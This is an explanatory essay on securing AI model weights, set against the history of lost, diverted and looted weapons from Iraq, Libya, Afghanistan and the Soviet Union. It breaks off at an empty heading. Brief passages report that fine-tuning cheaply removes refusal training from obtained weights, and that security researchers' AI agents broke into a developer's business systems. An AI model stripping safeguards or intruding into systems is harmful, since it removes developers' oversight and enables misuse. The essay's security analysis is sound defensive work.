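# Lessons from lost and stolen weapons for securing AI model weights

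## What are AI model weights, and why compare their theft with the loss of weapons?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers. It then multiplies those numbers by the weights and adds the results, through many layers, to predict what text should come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the predictions become useful. They store nearly everything the model can do, so anyone with a copy of the weights, ordinary software and enough chips can run the model.

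Companies that train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. There is very little public history to show how long companies can keep weights secret. Armies and states have a long, well-documented history of losing control of weapons and trying to get them back. Some of that experience applies to weights, but not all of it, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was.

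### How big the files are and where the copies sit

The size of a weights file is the number of weights times the number of bytes used to store each one. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in 2023, had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the same precision, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cited an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took up terabytes. RAND expected later models to be substantially larger.

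According to RAND, the large size of model weights helps defenders, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice or block than transferring a few pages. By contrast, a model's architecture, the design of how its layers fit together, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Two terabytes of weights still fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, so their size helps mainly against theft over a network.

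A developer always holds more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the cluster saves snapshots at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. The finished weights then go to the machines that answer users' requests. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, with the same file sitting unchanged through millions of requests. Developers also sell their models through large cloud companies, whose data centres then hold the weights too, and backups add more copies. Keeping every copy in isolated storage would solve much of this problem, but customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which RAND treats as a basic constraint on any commercial developer.

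### What a thief gains, and what a thief still needs

Training a model is expensive compared with running it. RAND cites training estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting staff and infrastructure. In 2024, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen GPT-4 before spending as much as its training cost.

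The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that serves a model from its own machines can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and close the accounts of those who abuse it. Monitoring and account bans don't work on a copy run elsewhere. The copy still refuses dangerous requests at first, because that training is in the weights themselves, but further training can remove the refusals. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that once someone has the weights, "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model.

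The evidence on refusals is fairly old for this field, but it consistently shows that someone with a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several results from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training.

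Developers have since looked for sturdier protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes work on removing harmful material from the training data so that the model learns less dangerous knowledge in the first place. One study found this ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It would limit a thief only if the developer had filtered the stolen model's training data. If the developer had relied on monitoring and refusals instead, the dangerous ability would still be in the stolen weights.

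It is less clear how long stolen weights keep their value, because newer models quickly overtake them. Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. For a country trying to catch up, the advantage fades, though it may still amount to years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similar estimate. For someone who wants to do a specific terrible thing, a stolen model that can help is just as useful after the developer releases a better one six months later.

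A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture, engineers who know how to deploy a large model, chips, and electricity. The thief may be able to infer much of the architecture from the structure of the weights. The amount of chips and electricity needed varies enormously with how widely the thief wants to use the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, released in 2024, has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory and draws around ten kilowatts. A two-terabyte model would therefore run on two or three such servers, which an ordinary office building could power. A government that wanted to use the same model across its ministries and hacking units would need a data centre. Nevo called the remaining requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a thief running a few servers, but it seems to understate what such a government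 would need.

### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

RAND, however, counted one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently. The clear case is LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. Meta asked hosting sites to remove the copies, which made them harder to find, but they remained available. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive attributed the leak to an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

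These leaks are consistent with the finding of no confirmed theft if "theft" means breaking into a developer's systems to take weights it meant to keep private. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, and the leak came from those recipients.

Two incidents in October 2026 involved AI developers directly. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it had not reached model weights, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). In the same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI told Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI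 employee accused of placing recording device*, that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights (copied them out of the systems meant to hold them). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a third development, which belongs in a different category. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability, but the weights never leave the developer's machines and the result is a different model.

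The record supports little more than the claim that no stolen frontier model has turned up in public. A developer whose weights someone copies still has its weights, and may never notice the theft. Russian intelligence used the update system of the software company SolarWinds to enter more than 200 organisations, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. By Nevo's account, it had about 14 months of undetected access, and the public still does not know everything it took. Companies and governments that do discover a theft have reasons to keep quiet.

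### Why weapons are a useful source of evidence

Weapons are a useful comparison mainly because people have kept records of losing them. Auditors have checked inventories, investigators have read serial numbers off recovered weapons, and courts have tried soldiers who sold them. *Global efforts to control MANPADS*, Schroeder's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows how detailed the evidence can be. UN investigators spotted what looked like nine recently smuggled anti-aircraft missiles in film footage of Liberian rebels. Investigators working for a French judge reportedly used serial numbers to trace the two missiles that killed Rwanda's president in 1994 to a batch sold to Uganda, though the missiles' origin remains unclear.

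No comparable record exists for model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to judge which attacks were feasible, and took its real-world examples from attacks on digital systems in general. Its feasibility scores are a rough average of expert opinion. That was probably the best method available in 2024, but it relies heavily on judgement. The weapons record offers some way of checking that judgement against what custodians (the armies, states or companies responsible for guarding something) have managed to do.

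The weapons record also has gaps. Schroeder calls the data on how armed groups get missiles "patchy", and estimates can change sharply. In 2004 US intelligence analysts tripled their estimate of black-market missiles worldwide, to 6,000, after taking account of looting in Iraq. Such figures give only an order of magnitude.

### Five routes of loss

Custodians lose weapons in several ways, and a single war can involve most of them. The Harvard scholar Mark Kramer, quoted by Schroeder, says guerrillas in Chechnya got Russian anti-aircraft missiles from unguarded warehouses, from stocks they captured in ambushes, from criminal gangs and from Russian troops who sold them at a discount. These include cases of capture, in which an enemy takes weapons by force; theft, in which an outsider takes them from a store; and insider sale, in which someone with authorised access sells weapons they are supposed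 to guard.

The fourth route is the collapse of the custodian. When a government falls, its guards go home, leaving every depot open at once. Iraq held an estimated 5,000 shoulder-fired missiles when US troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, and looters took many of them. Schroeder considers such sudden collapses the greatest threat to control efforts.

The fifth route is deliberate transfer. It is not a security failure, but it belongs on the list because governments have given away so many of the weapons that later caused trouble. Schroeder judges that transfers from governments have historically been a major source, perhaps the largest, of shoulder-fired missiles for insurgents and terrorists. Libya supplied them to Palestinian militants and the Provisional IRA in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1980s, the United States sent hundreds of its Stinger missiles to Afghan rebels but refused to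 sell them to Jordan and Saudi Arabia because it feared diversion, the passing of a weapon from its authorised holder to an unauthorised one. The CIA had little direct control over the groups it armed, and the missiles spread widely, including to terrorists.

Nobody had to get past a guard for that to happen, or for the two known leaks of weights, both of which began with a developer sharing a model on purpose. Publishing weights openly is the most extreme form of sharing because it gives them to everyone at once, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after release. Considering only intruders and disloyal staff would therefore leave out deliberate sharing, the one route by which weights are publicly known to have got loose.

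### The parts of a shoulder-fired missile

The weapon that comes up most often in this history is the shoulder-fired missile, an anti-aircraft missile that one person or a small crew can carry and fire. Official documents call it MANPADS, for man-portable air defence system. Most types home in on the heat of the target aircraft and need no guidance after launch. Schroeder gives estimates of 1 million missiles produced and 500,000 to 750,000 still in the world's stocks in the mid-2000s. He also cites a US State Department count of 25 civilian aircraft brought down and 600 people killed. These losses explain why governments have put more effort into tracking and recovering these missiles than most other portable arms.

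The common heat-seeking types have three parts. The missile comes sealed in a tube, which the user discards after firing. A reusable launcher, often called a gripstock, clips onto the tube and holds the trigger and much of the electronics. A small single-use battery powers the weapon for the minute or less in which the user aims and fires. (Some heavier types differ. The Swedish RBS-70, which follows a laser beam, consists of a stand, a sight and a missile.)

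No part is of much use alone, so in 2000 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms exports, agreed that countries buying these weapons should count missiles and launchers physically and store them separately, so that a thief who breaks into one building doesn't get a complete weapon. The division into parts also makes statistics on losses harder to interpret. A report of a thousand missing "missiles" may refer to complete weapons or only to sealed tubes without launchers, which are much less dangerous.

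## How do weapons reach an enemy through capture and onward supply?

Capture often follows deliberate transfer, when a government gives weapons to an ally and an enemy takes them from that ally. The best documented example is the arsenal of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that overran large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. The main source is *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), a three-year study by Conflict Armament Research, a London organisation that examines weapons in war zones and traces their origins.

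### How investigators traced the weapons

The investigators visited the Iraqi and Kurdish forces fighting the group and examined what those forces had recovered from it. They worked in Iraq from July 2014 to November 2017, but in Syria only until September 2015, when the Kurdish authorities in Iraq restricted border crossings. Over 111 days of inspections, they documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition, from rifle cartridges to anti-tank rockets.

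A trace begins with the markings. A weapon usually carries a serial number, and rockets and boxes of cartridges carry a lot number, which a factory gives to everything it makes from the same batch of materials. The investigators photographed these marks and asked the manufacturing country's government who had bought the item. Officials there could look up the export licence and the end-user certificate, in which a buyer declares that it is the final user and usually promises not to pass the weapons on without the seller's consent. The investigators then asked the buyer what it had done with the item. Many traces ended there because the buyer did not answer. The US government, the buyer in many of the cases, had not replied when the study came out.

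The investigators could use some evidence without a reply from anyone. Almost half of the weapons, 845 of them, had serial numbers close to that of another identical weapon in the sample. They formed 240 sets, and the weapons in each set had probably left the factory together and travelled in the same or successive shipments. Ammunition from the same lot also turned up in different towns, and the investigators could connect those towns on a map to sketch the group's supply roads along the Tigris and the Euphrates and between northern Syria and Mosul.

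### What the group captured from Iraq

In mid-2014 the Islamic State defeated Iraqi army units around Mosul and took a large part of their weapons. It sent some of them straight to Kobane, a Kurdish-held town in northern Syria that it besieged from September 2014 to January 2015. Investigators who reached Kobane a month after the siege found an American armoured truck, a machine gun that Bulgaria had sold to Iraq's defence ministry in 2005, and 19 boxes of cartridges that Serbia had supplied in 2004 to the multinational command equipping Iraq's new forces.

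Conflict Armament Research showed that at least 12 percent of the weapons came from Iraqi stocks. That figure combines 171 weapons with pre-2003 Iraqi arsenal stamps and 42 that the supplying governments confirmed selling to Iraq. The real share is probably much higher. Iraq's records are incomplete, Syria's were unavailable, and the Syrian army did not stamp the weapons it imported. Most of the group's guns were old Soviet-type models of the kind both armies used, and of those with a known date of manufacture, more than 60 percent were made before 1990.

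### Weapons bought for Syrian rebels

More than 15 percent of the ammunition dated from 2010 or later, compared with under 2 percent of the weapons, and much of that recent ammunition had not come from the Iraqi army. The United States and Saudi Arabia had bought Soviet-type arms in Eastern Europe, mainly from Bulgaria and Romania, and apparently passed them through Jordan and Turkey to rebels fighting the Syrian government. Both buyers had signed certificates promising not to pass the arms on without permission. The exporting states told the investigators that they considered the United States to have diverted the weapons in cases where the certificate contained this promise.

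The fastest case involved a guided anti-tank missile. Bulgaria exported it to the US Army through an American police-equipment dealer on 12 December 2015. On 9 February 2016, 59 days later, Iraqi police recovered its launch tube from the Islamic State in Ramadi. That December, a Syrian rebel group, Jaysh al-Nasr, published a photograph of its fighters with a missile from the same lot, with a serial number 79 away. The first missile therefore probably reached the Islamic State through Syrian rebels, although nobody has shown how.

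In another case, Romania delivered 9,252 anti-armour rockets to the US Army in December 2014. In July 2016 the Islamic State released a video of equipment it had just captured from the New Syrian Army, a rebel force that the United States had armed and trained to fight the group. A crate in the video shows the lot number of the Romanian delivery. Iraqi forces had already recovered rockets from the same lot in Fallujah on 26 June, within days of the battle with the New Syrian Army, so the Islamic State had probably obtained some of them by another route as well. Rebel factions also merged and changed sides, and the investigators could not rule out direct supply from Jordanian or Turkish territory.

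### What battlefield sampling can and cannot show

A single recovered item can prove that a supply path existed and show how quickly a weapon moved along it. One launch tube established that a missile could go from a Bulgarian exporter to the Islamic State in under two months. Estimating how much of the group's arsenal came by each path is far harder, because the recovered items are not a random sample.

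The investigators saw only weapons that friendly forces had recovered and still held, and in Syria they worked only in the Kurdish north-east. A single large find can also distort the totals, as one cache near Mosul held 183 Chinese machine guns, 14 percent of all the weapons documented in Iraq. American-made weapons made up 2 percent of the sample, although the group's propaganda often showed them. Conflict Armament Research suggests that soldiers prized captured American-type rifles and may have handed them out again before the investigators arrived. Cartridges for such rifles turned up at 20 sites but the rifles themselves at only eight, which supports this explanation.

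Tracing has limits. Small-calibre cartridges made up almost 93 percent of the ammunition, and most were loose, without the boxes that carry lot numbers. Factories also split lots between customers. Iraqi forces took one rocket from a convoy near Fallujah, and Bulgaria had sold rockets from the same lot to France, Mauritania and the US Army. None of the three had replied to enquiries, so the rocket could have come from any of them.

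Conflict Armament Research concluded that foreign supplies to the rebels had given the Islamic State many more weapons, and much better ones, than it would have got through capture alone. The evidence on quality is good, since the group had recent guided missiles, and rockets with double warheads designed to defeat modern tank armour. The claim about quantity is less certain because nobody knows how much came from captured army stocks.

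### Governments as a source of shoulder-fired missiles

Shoulder-fired missiles have followed similar paths for longer. In his survey for the Stockholm institute, Schroeder ranked governments as perhaps the largest source, based on individual cases. In 1973 Italian police found two Soviet-designed missiles, reportedly from Libya, on a balcony near Rome's airport, ready to fire at an Israeli airliner. Shipments by governments fell sharply after the cold war but did not stop. UN investigators and Western officials accused Iran of sending dozens of missiles to an Islamist alliance in Somalia in the 2000s.

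By then, the main exporting states had agreed to supply these missiles only to governments or their authorised agents. The agreement has not stopped some governments from supplying armed groups. *Persistent Perils* (Schroeder, 2024), a study for the Geneva research centre Small Arms Survey, compiled 237 reports of illicit missiles in the Middle East and North Africa between January 2015 and August 2023. Armed groups in at least nine states and territories held advanced types, which came mainly from foreign governments. Iran supplied groups in more places than any other government.

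The case against Iran rests partly on serial numbers. In January 2013 Yemeni authorities stopped a ship, the *Jihan*, carrying 67 missile parts. UN investigators and private analysts identified Iran as the most likely source. Five years later the armed wing of Hamas paraded in Gaza with two Chinese-designed launchers from the same year and lot as one on the ship. Their serial numbers were nine and ten places away from that launcher's. The group had clipped the two launchers to older Soviet-type tubes, which the launchers may not be able to fire.

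Chinese FN-6 missiles may have passed through two governments and a rebel movement before reaching the Islamic State. According to officials and rebels who spoke to the *New York Times*, Qatar bought several dozen from Sudan and sent them through Turkey to Syrian rebels in about 2012. Sudan denied it, but Schroeder found that the manufacturing dates fit the account. By 2014 the Islamic State had an FN-6 in Iraq and used it to shoot down an army helicopter.

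These findings come from photographs and videos, many of which armed groups published. Nearly half show incomplete weapons, and the same missile can appear several times. Schroeder therefore has no count of missiles, and infers from models, markings and alliances that governments are the main source. The inference is strongest for models that few governments own.

Sudan is a current example of this. *Arsenal Upgrades* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, has displayed at least eight models of missile, five of them advanced, more than any other armed group in the region. One is the FN-16, a successor to the FN-6. Nobody had previously documented the FN-16 outside government hands, and only a handful of countries are known to have imported it, so Schroeder considers it highly likely that a state supplied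 the missiles or helped the group get them. The United Arab Emirates allegedly sent the group weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, through Chad. UN investigators found the allegations credible, but the Emirates deny supplying the group.

The group also captured missiles from the army, although Schroeder could definitively trace only one find, a set of launch tubes filmed in a Khartoum store in 2023. Before these losses, Sudan had reportedly sold missiles for use in a war abroad.

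### The weakest recipient

In most of these cases, the original supplier handed weapons to a partner, which then lost them or gave them away. Once a supplier has handed weapons over, better security at its own depots does little to reduce the total risk.

Overall security depends largely on the weakest recipient, but also on the number of recipients. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government has a 1 percent chance of losing weapons from its own stores in a year, and a partner it supplies has a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (0.99 × 0.70), or about 31 percent. Making the government's own stores perfectly secure would reduce that only to 30 percent. Ten partners with a 5 percent risk each would have a combined risk of about 40 percent, even though none of them is especially weak.

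A recipient can be a weak point because of what it intends to do with weapons, as well as how well it guards them. The US Army could presumably guard Bulgarian missiles better than almost anyone, but Bulgaria still lost control of them through the US Army because the United States chose to pass them on. A supplier may not even choose who receives the weapons next. According to Conflict Armament Research, Washington and Riyadh let Syria's neighbours, notably Jordan and Turkey, decide which Syrian groups received weapons.

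International guidelines on shoulder-fired missiles reflect this reasoning by requiring exporters to consider the recipient government's "ability and willingness" to prevent theft, loss and unauthorised resale. Such checks can work when an exporter takes them seriously. Schroeder describes how traffickers acting for Angolan rebels tried to buy advanced missiles from Russia with false end-user certificates. The Russians became suspicious and ended the talks before supplying any missiles.

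### Recipients that kept control

Partners' record of keeping shared weapons secure is mixed, so it does not show that the only safe policy is never to share. In the Middle East and North Africa, Schroeder found no shoulder-fired missile made by a Western state outside government control between 2015 and 2023. He takes this as a sign that Western export controls and storage remain strong. It may also mean that Western governments kept these missiles away from the riskiest recipients, which would support the weakest-recipient argument. The result contrasts with what happened to the Eastern European rockets that the United States bought for Syrian rebels.

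Armed groups can also hold on to what they receive. The Chinese-designed missiles that probably came through Iran have turned up almost entirely with groups tied to Tehran, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. (A possible exception is a launcher of the same family, from an unknown source, that Sudan's army captured from the Rapid Support Forces in 2025.) By contrast, the FN-6s sent to Syria spread to the Islamic State and to an arms dealer in Lebanon. One plausible reason for the difference is that Iran's partners are relatively unified and want to keep their supplier's goodwill, while the Syrian rebels were many rival factions that merged and captured weapons from one another. If so, a recipient's cohesion matters more than whether it is a state.

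Ukraine is the largest recent test of whether weapons supplied to an ally reach others. AFP's *'No proof' of mass diversion of Ukraine arms to criminals* (2025) reports that the Small Arms Survey and a Ukrainian research centre found little evidence that armed groups and criminals were getting a large share of the Western weapons there. Russia has alleged that criminals are obtaining them on a large scale. Ukraine is a functioning state fighting for survival, so it has strong reason to keep scarce weapons for its own soldiers. Even so, its authorities have seized substantially more illegal weapons since the invasion began. The Small Arms Survey's *Weapons Compass* describes civilians finding and stockpiling weapons that soldiers lost or abandoned at the front, including recent portable missiles and rockets, which could still reach criminals or extremists.

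## What happens to weapons when the state guarding them collapses?

Ukraine has a functioning government to look after its Western weapons, but the governments of Albania in 1997, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011 lost control of their depots altogether. In Afghanistan in 2021, a single new authority took over most of the arsenal. Russia likewise took over the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons after 1991, which is the best case on record of weapons staying secure after the state guarding them collapsed.

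### Albania, 1997

In early 1997 several large pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania, and much of the population lost savings. Protests became an armed revolt, soldiers and police deserted, and people looted the army's depots. The looters included both groups of ordinary people and criminal gangs, according to the demining centre GICHD. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, reports that they took 549,775 weapons and more than 839 million pieces of ammunition. That was roughly one weapon for every five or six of Albania's about three million people.

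Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* gives a higher figure of over 600,000 weapons, so the lower count is less certain than its exactness suggests. About 16 ammunition stores also burned, scattering unexploded shells over the surrounding land. Many of the guns ended up in Kosovo, where ethnic Albanian guerrillas were at war with Serbian forces by the following year. The government had collected about 41 percent of the looted guns by 2005. SEESAC, a Belgrade body that supports arms control in the region, reports in *Firearms Confiscated in Albania (2012-2016)* (2019) that the authorities could not estimate how many illegal firearms civilians still held in those years.

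### Iraq, 2003

Iraq's arsenal was far larger. GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, describes hundreds of thousands of tons of munitions spread across the country. The US knew so little about them that the highest pre-war estimate was five times the lowest.

American commanders prioritized taking Baghdad quickly and finding weapons of mass destruction. They expected Iraqi army units to surrender intact and then guard the country, including their own depots, and they made no fallback plan. The units broke up instead, and looting began as soon as the government fell in April. On 23 May the American-led occupation authority formally dissolved the Iraqi army. The order came too late to have caused the first wave of looting, but it made bringing the guards back much harder.

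Much of the looting was organised. American assessors who visited the bases of Iraq's Republican Guard between April and June found that looters had concentrated on the storage areas, probably with help or leadership from Iraqi military personnel. In early 2004 reviewers assessed 401 sites and rated most of them as low in vulnerability because they were abandoned or already emptied by looters. American and allied troops could guard only a very small percentage of the sites.

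The looters also took shoulder-fired missiles. Schroeder reports that the US estimate of black-market missiles jumped after the looting, and the size of the increase implies that analysts thought roughly 4,000 of Iraq's 5,000 missiles were out of government control.

These missiles did less damage than might be expected from how many there were. By 2011 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, had counted 75 US military helicopters lost in Iraq since the invasion. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* (2015), enemy fire brought down about half of them, and missiles accounted for only some of those. Ordinary explosives did much more harm. Insurgents turned looted munitions into roadside bombs, and by 2005 such bombs were causing about half of American combat casualties.

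The US military began destroying Iraqi munitions under a central programme in September 2003, five months after the looting started. The programme received more than $1 billion over the next three years, while the Pentagon spent $4.9 billion on countering improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan over about the same period. The programme and other military disposal work had accounted for 417,000 tons of munitions by the time of GAO's audit. GAO could estimate only that between thousands and millions of tons were still missing.

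### Libya, 2011

When rebels overran Libya's depots in 2011, news reports often said the country had 20,000 shoulder-fired missiles. The number came from the head of the US military's Africa Command, and officials later explained that it counted major components such as missiles and launchers separately. Contractors for the US State Department then collected data at more than 80 storage sites and found evidence that Libya had received at least 17,546 missiles between 1973 and 1986.

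Even that number is much higher than the number lost. Libya had fired some of the missiles in training and combat and passed others on, and NATO aircraft bombed dozens of munitions stores during the war. International teams secured or otherwise accounted for about 5,000 missiles and components. A British official estimated that between 3,000 and 12,000 missiles were still missing in 2013. The upper estimate is close to total imports minus those 5,000 items, so it probably overstates the loss.

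UN investigators linked missile launch tubes found in Lebanon, Mali, Tunisia and the Central African Republic to Libyan stocks. Yet the Small Arms Survey found no documented missile attack on an airliner in North Africa in the four years after the looting. The only documented hit on any aircraft in the region was on an Egyptian military helicopter in January 2014, and the attackers used a newer type of missile that Libya is not known to have owned.

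Age explains much of this. Nearly all of Libya's missiles were Strela-2Ms, a Soviet design from around 1970 with an estimated shelf life of 10 to 20 years. The last shipments had arrived 25 years before the war. Specialists who examined 499 launch tubes in 2012 and 2013 found that about a quarter were damaged beyond use. The design had never been very effective either. Only about 3 percent of the Strela-2 missiles that Afghan fighters fired in the 1980s hit their targets.

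Many looters also had incomplete weapons. Governments normally buy several missiles for each launcher, and looters often took the tubes alone. The seizures that UN investigators examined in the four countries contained 32 missiles or launch tubes but only four launchers. Few of the new owners knew how to use the weapons. One widely published photograph shows a Libyan rebel aiming an upside-down tube at ground troops, with no launcher attached.

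Some militias also had reasons to keep their missiles. They treated the missiles as military assets and bargaining chips. An analyst who studied the militias said many commanders feared attacks on airliners because their own families flew.

It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed. Experts who tested some recovered Strela-2M components found them still serviceable, although the UN did not report how many they tested. Even so, a terrorist group would have had to risk a complicated operation on a missile that might not launch. Libya's neighbours were therefore partly lucky that its government had bought its missiles so long ago. But simpler weapons from the same depots, namely guns and ammunition, fuelled crime and conflict across North Africa.

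### Afghanistan, 2021

The Afghan army collapsed district by district between April and August 2021, and the Taliban took the equipment on each base as it fell. The most detailed count of the small arms comes from a March 2022 Pentagon report, which Schroeder (2024) compared with other records in *Calculable Losses?*. The United States had procured 427,015 small arms and light weapons for Afghan forces since 2005, and the Pentagon estimated that 316,260 of them, nearly three-quarters, were still in the country.

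The Pentagon marked the data in one of the estimate's key sources "LOW CONFIDENCE" and expected actual stocks to be lower. Years earlier, American auditors had found serious errors in the Pentagon's databases. In February 2022, a Taliban official claimed that the group had taken more than 300,000 light arms, which gives the estimate some support. The estimate covers only weapons procured by the United States. Other countries exported more than 300,000 weapons to Afghanistan, but the two totals cannot be added because the United States may have paid for some of those exports.

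The US equipment left behind in Afghanistan was worth about $7.1 billion, according to a Pentagon figure cited in the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the US special inspector general for Afghanistan. The Taliban's security forces got the core of their equipment from this stock. Some American politicians claimed that the Taliban had captured $80 billion worth, about 11 times as much. That is roughly what the United States had spent on the Afghan security forces over two decades, including training and salaries. The report puts that spending at nearly $90 billion.

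Accounts disagree about where the weapons went next. *Open Markets* (Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco, 2025) reports no evidence of massive losses from Taliban control. It describes smuggling into Pakistan as a "slow drip", probably with at least the tacit approval of low-level Taliban officials. This assessment rests partly on prices that researchers checked at informal arms markets between 2022 and 2024. American M4 and M16 rifles became more expensive in two eastern provinces, whereas prices should have fallen if the Taliban had lost control of most of the American rifles and they had reached the market. (The study gives the increases as 13 and 38 percent, but the average prices it reports imply that both were over 100 percent.) Night-vision devices became about 70 percent cheaper, so the Taliban may have lost more of those, or demand may have fallen.

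Anonymous sources told the BBC in 2025 that the Taliban had taken about a million weapons and pieces of equipment, and had admitted to a UN committee that at least half were "unaccounted" for. This account and the market research could both be right, because the million includes more than small arms, and a rifle missing from the Taliban's records may still be in the hands of one of their commanders. Blancafort and colleagues found that many commanders regard captured weapons as their own property and resist registering them.

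Some weapons left in Afghanistan have almost certainly reached other armed groups. Arab News' *Half a million weapons lost or smuggled after Taliban takeover in Afghanistan* cites a February 2025 UN report that describes the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement fighting Pakistan's government, as one of the groups with access to captured weapons. Dawn reported a *Washington Post* finding that the attackers who hijacked a Pakistani train, the Jaffar Express, had used American-made weapons left in Afghanistan. The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) cites estimates of more than 600 attacks by the Pakistani Taliban in 2025, but nobody has published a count of those that involved captured weapons.

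The Taliban have clearly kept a good deal of American equipment. In September 2026, CBS News' *25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again* (2026) described their forces patrolling Kabul in American armoured vehicles with American weapons. The Taliban and Pakistani governments still dispute who is smuggling what across the border. In August 2026, Pakistan dismissed a Taliban claim about weapons smuggling as "frivolous", according to Geo News' *Pakistan dismisses Afghan Taliban claim of weapons smuggling as 'frivolous'* (2026).

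The Taliban hold on to the weapons mostly out of self-interest. Blancafort and colleagues argue that the leadership sees loose weapons as a possible source of resistance to its rule. In November 2024 the Taliban's supreme leader reserved for himself the right to authorise any distribution of weapons. A group that inherits weapons and has this motive can limit leakage to the open market, but it can also arm its allies.

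### How the Soviet warheads returned to Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had around 30,000 nuclear warheads by outside estimates. Its forces kept tactical warheads, for battlefield use, in many republics. Strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, were in only four republics: Russia, Ukraine (about 1,900), Kazakhstan (about 1,400) and Belarus (81). The economy was collapsing, and officers often waited months for their pay.

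The tactical warheads were the easiest to carry off, and they went back to Russia first. Moscow had started withdrawing them from the outlying republics before the break-up, and in December 1991 the new states with nuclear weapons on their soil agreed that the rest should go to Russia by July 1992. Troops from the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Soviet defence ministry in charge of warhead storage, took the warheads by guarded train from their depots to storage sites and dismantling plants in Russia. Ukraine halted its shipments in March 1992 because it wanted assurance that Russia would destroy the weapons. It soon resumed them, and the last tactical warheads left in May.

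Removing the strategic warheads took four more years, mainly because Ukraine wanted compensation and security assurances in return. In May 1992 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia, which would compensate it with fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost. That December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise Russia broke in 2014. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

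Nobody has produced evidence that a complete warhead went missing. Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's security council, said in 1997 that Russia could not account for dozens of suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. The Russian government denied this, and none has surfaced since.

### What the Nunn-Lugar programme paid for

In late 1991 the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Congress renewed the funding year after year, and the programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction.

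The United States first signed a general agreement with the recipient government, covering matters such as legal liability, taxes and the American right to check how the recipient used the aid. The Pentagon then signed a narrower agreement with the ministry responsible for a particular task, such as moving warheads or destroying missile silos. The Pentagon mostly supplied equipment and hired contractors instead of handing over cash, and American officials later inspected what it had delivered.

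The early aid included armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire, security equipment for the railway wagons that carried them, and containers for the uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads. Later projects cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and built a large store for nuclear material at Mayak in the Urals. By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, which means removing them from their missiles or aircraft. Russia dismantled the warheads itself and did not let the Americans watch.

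### Project Sapphire

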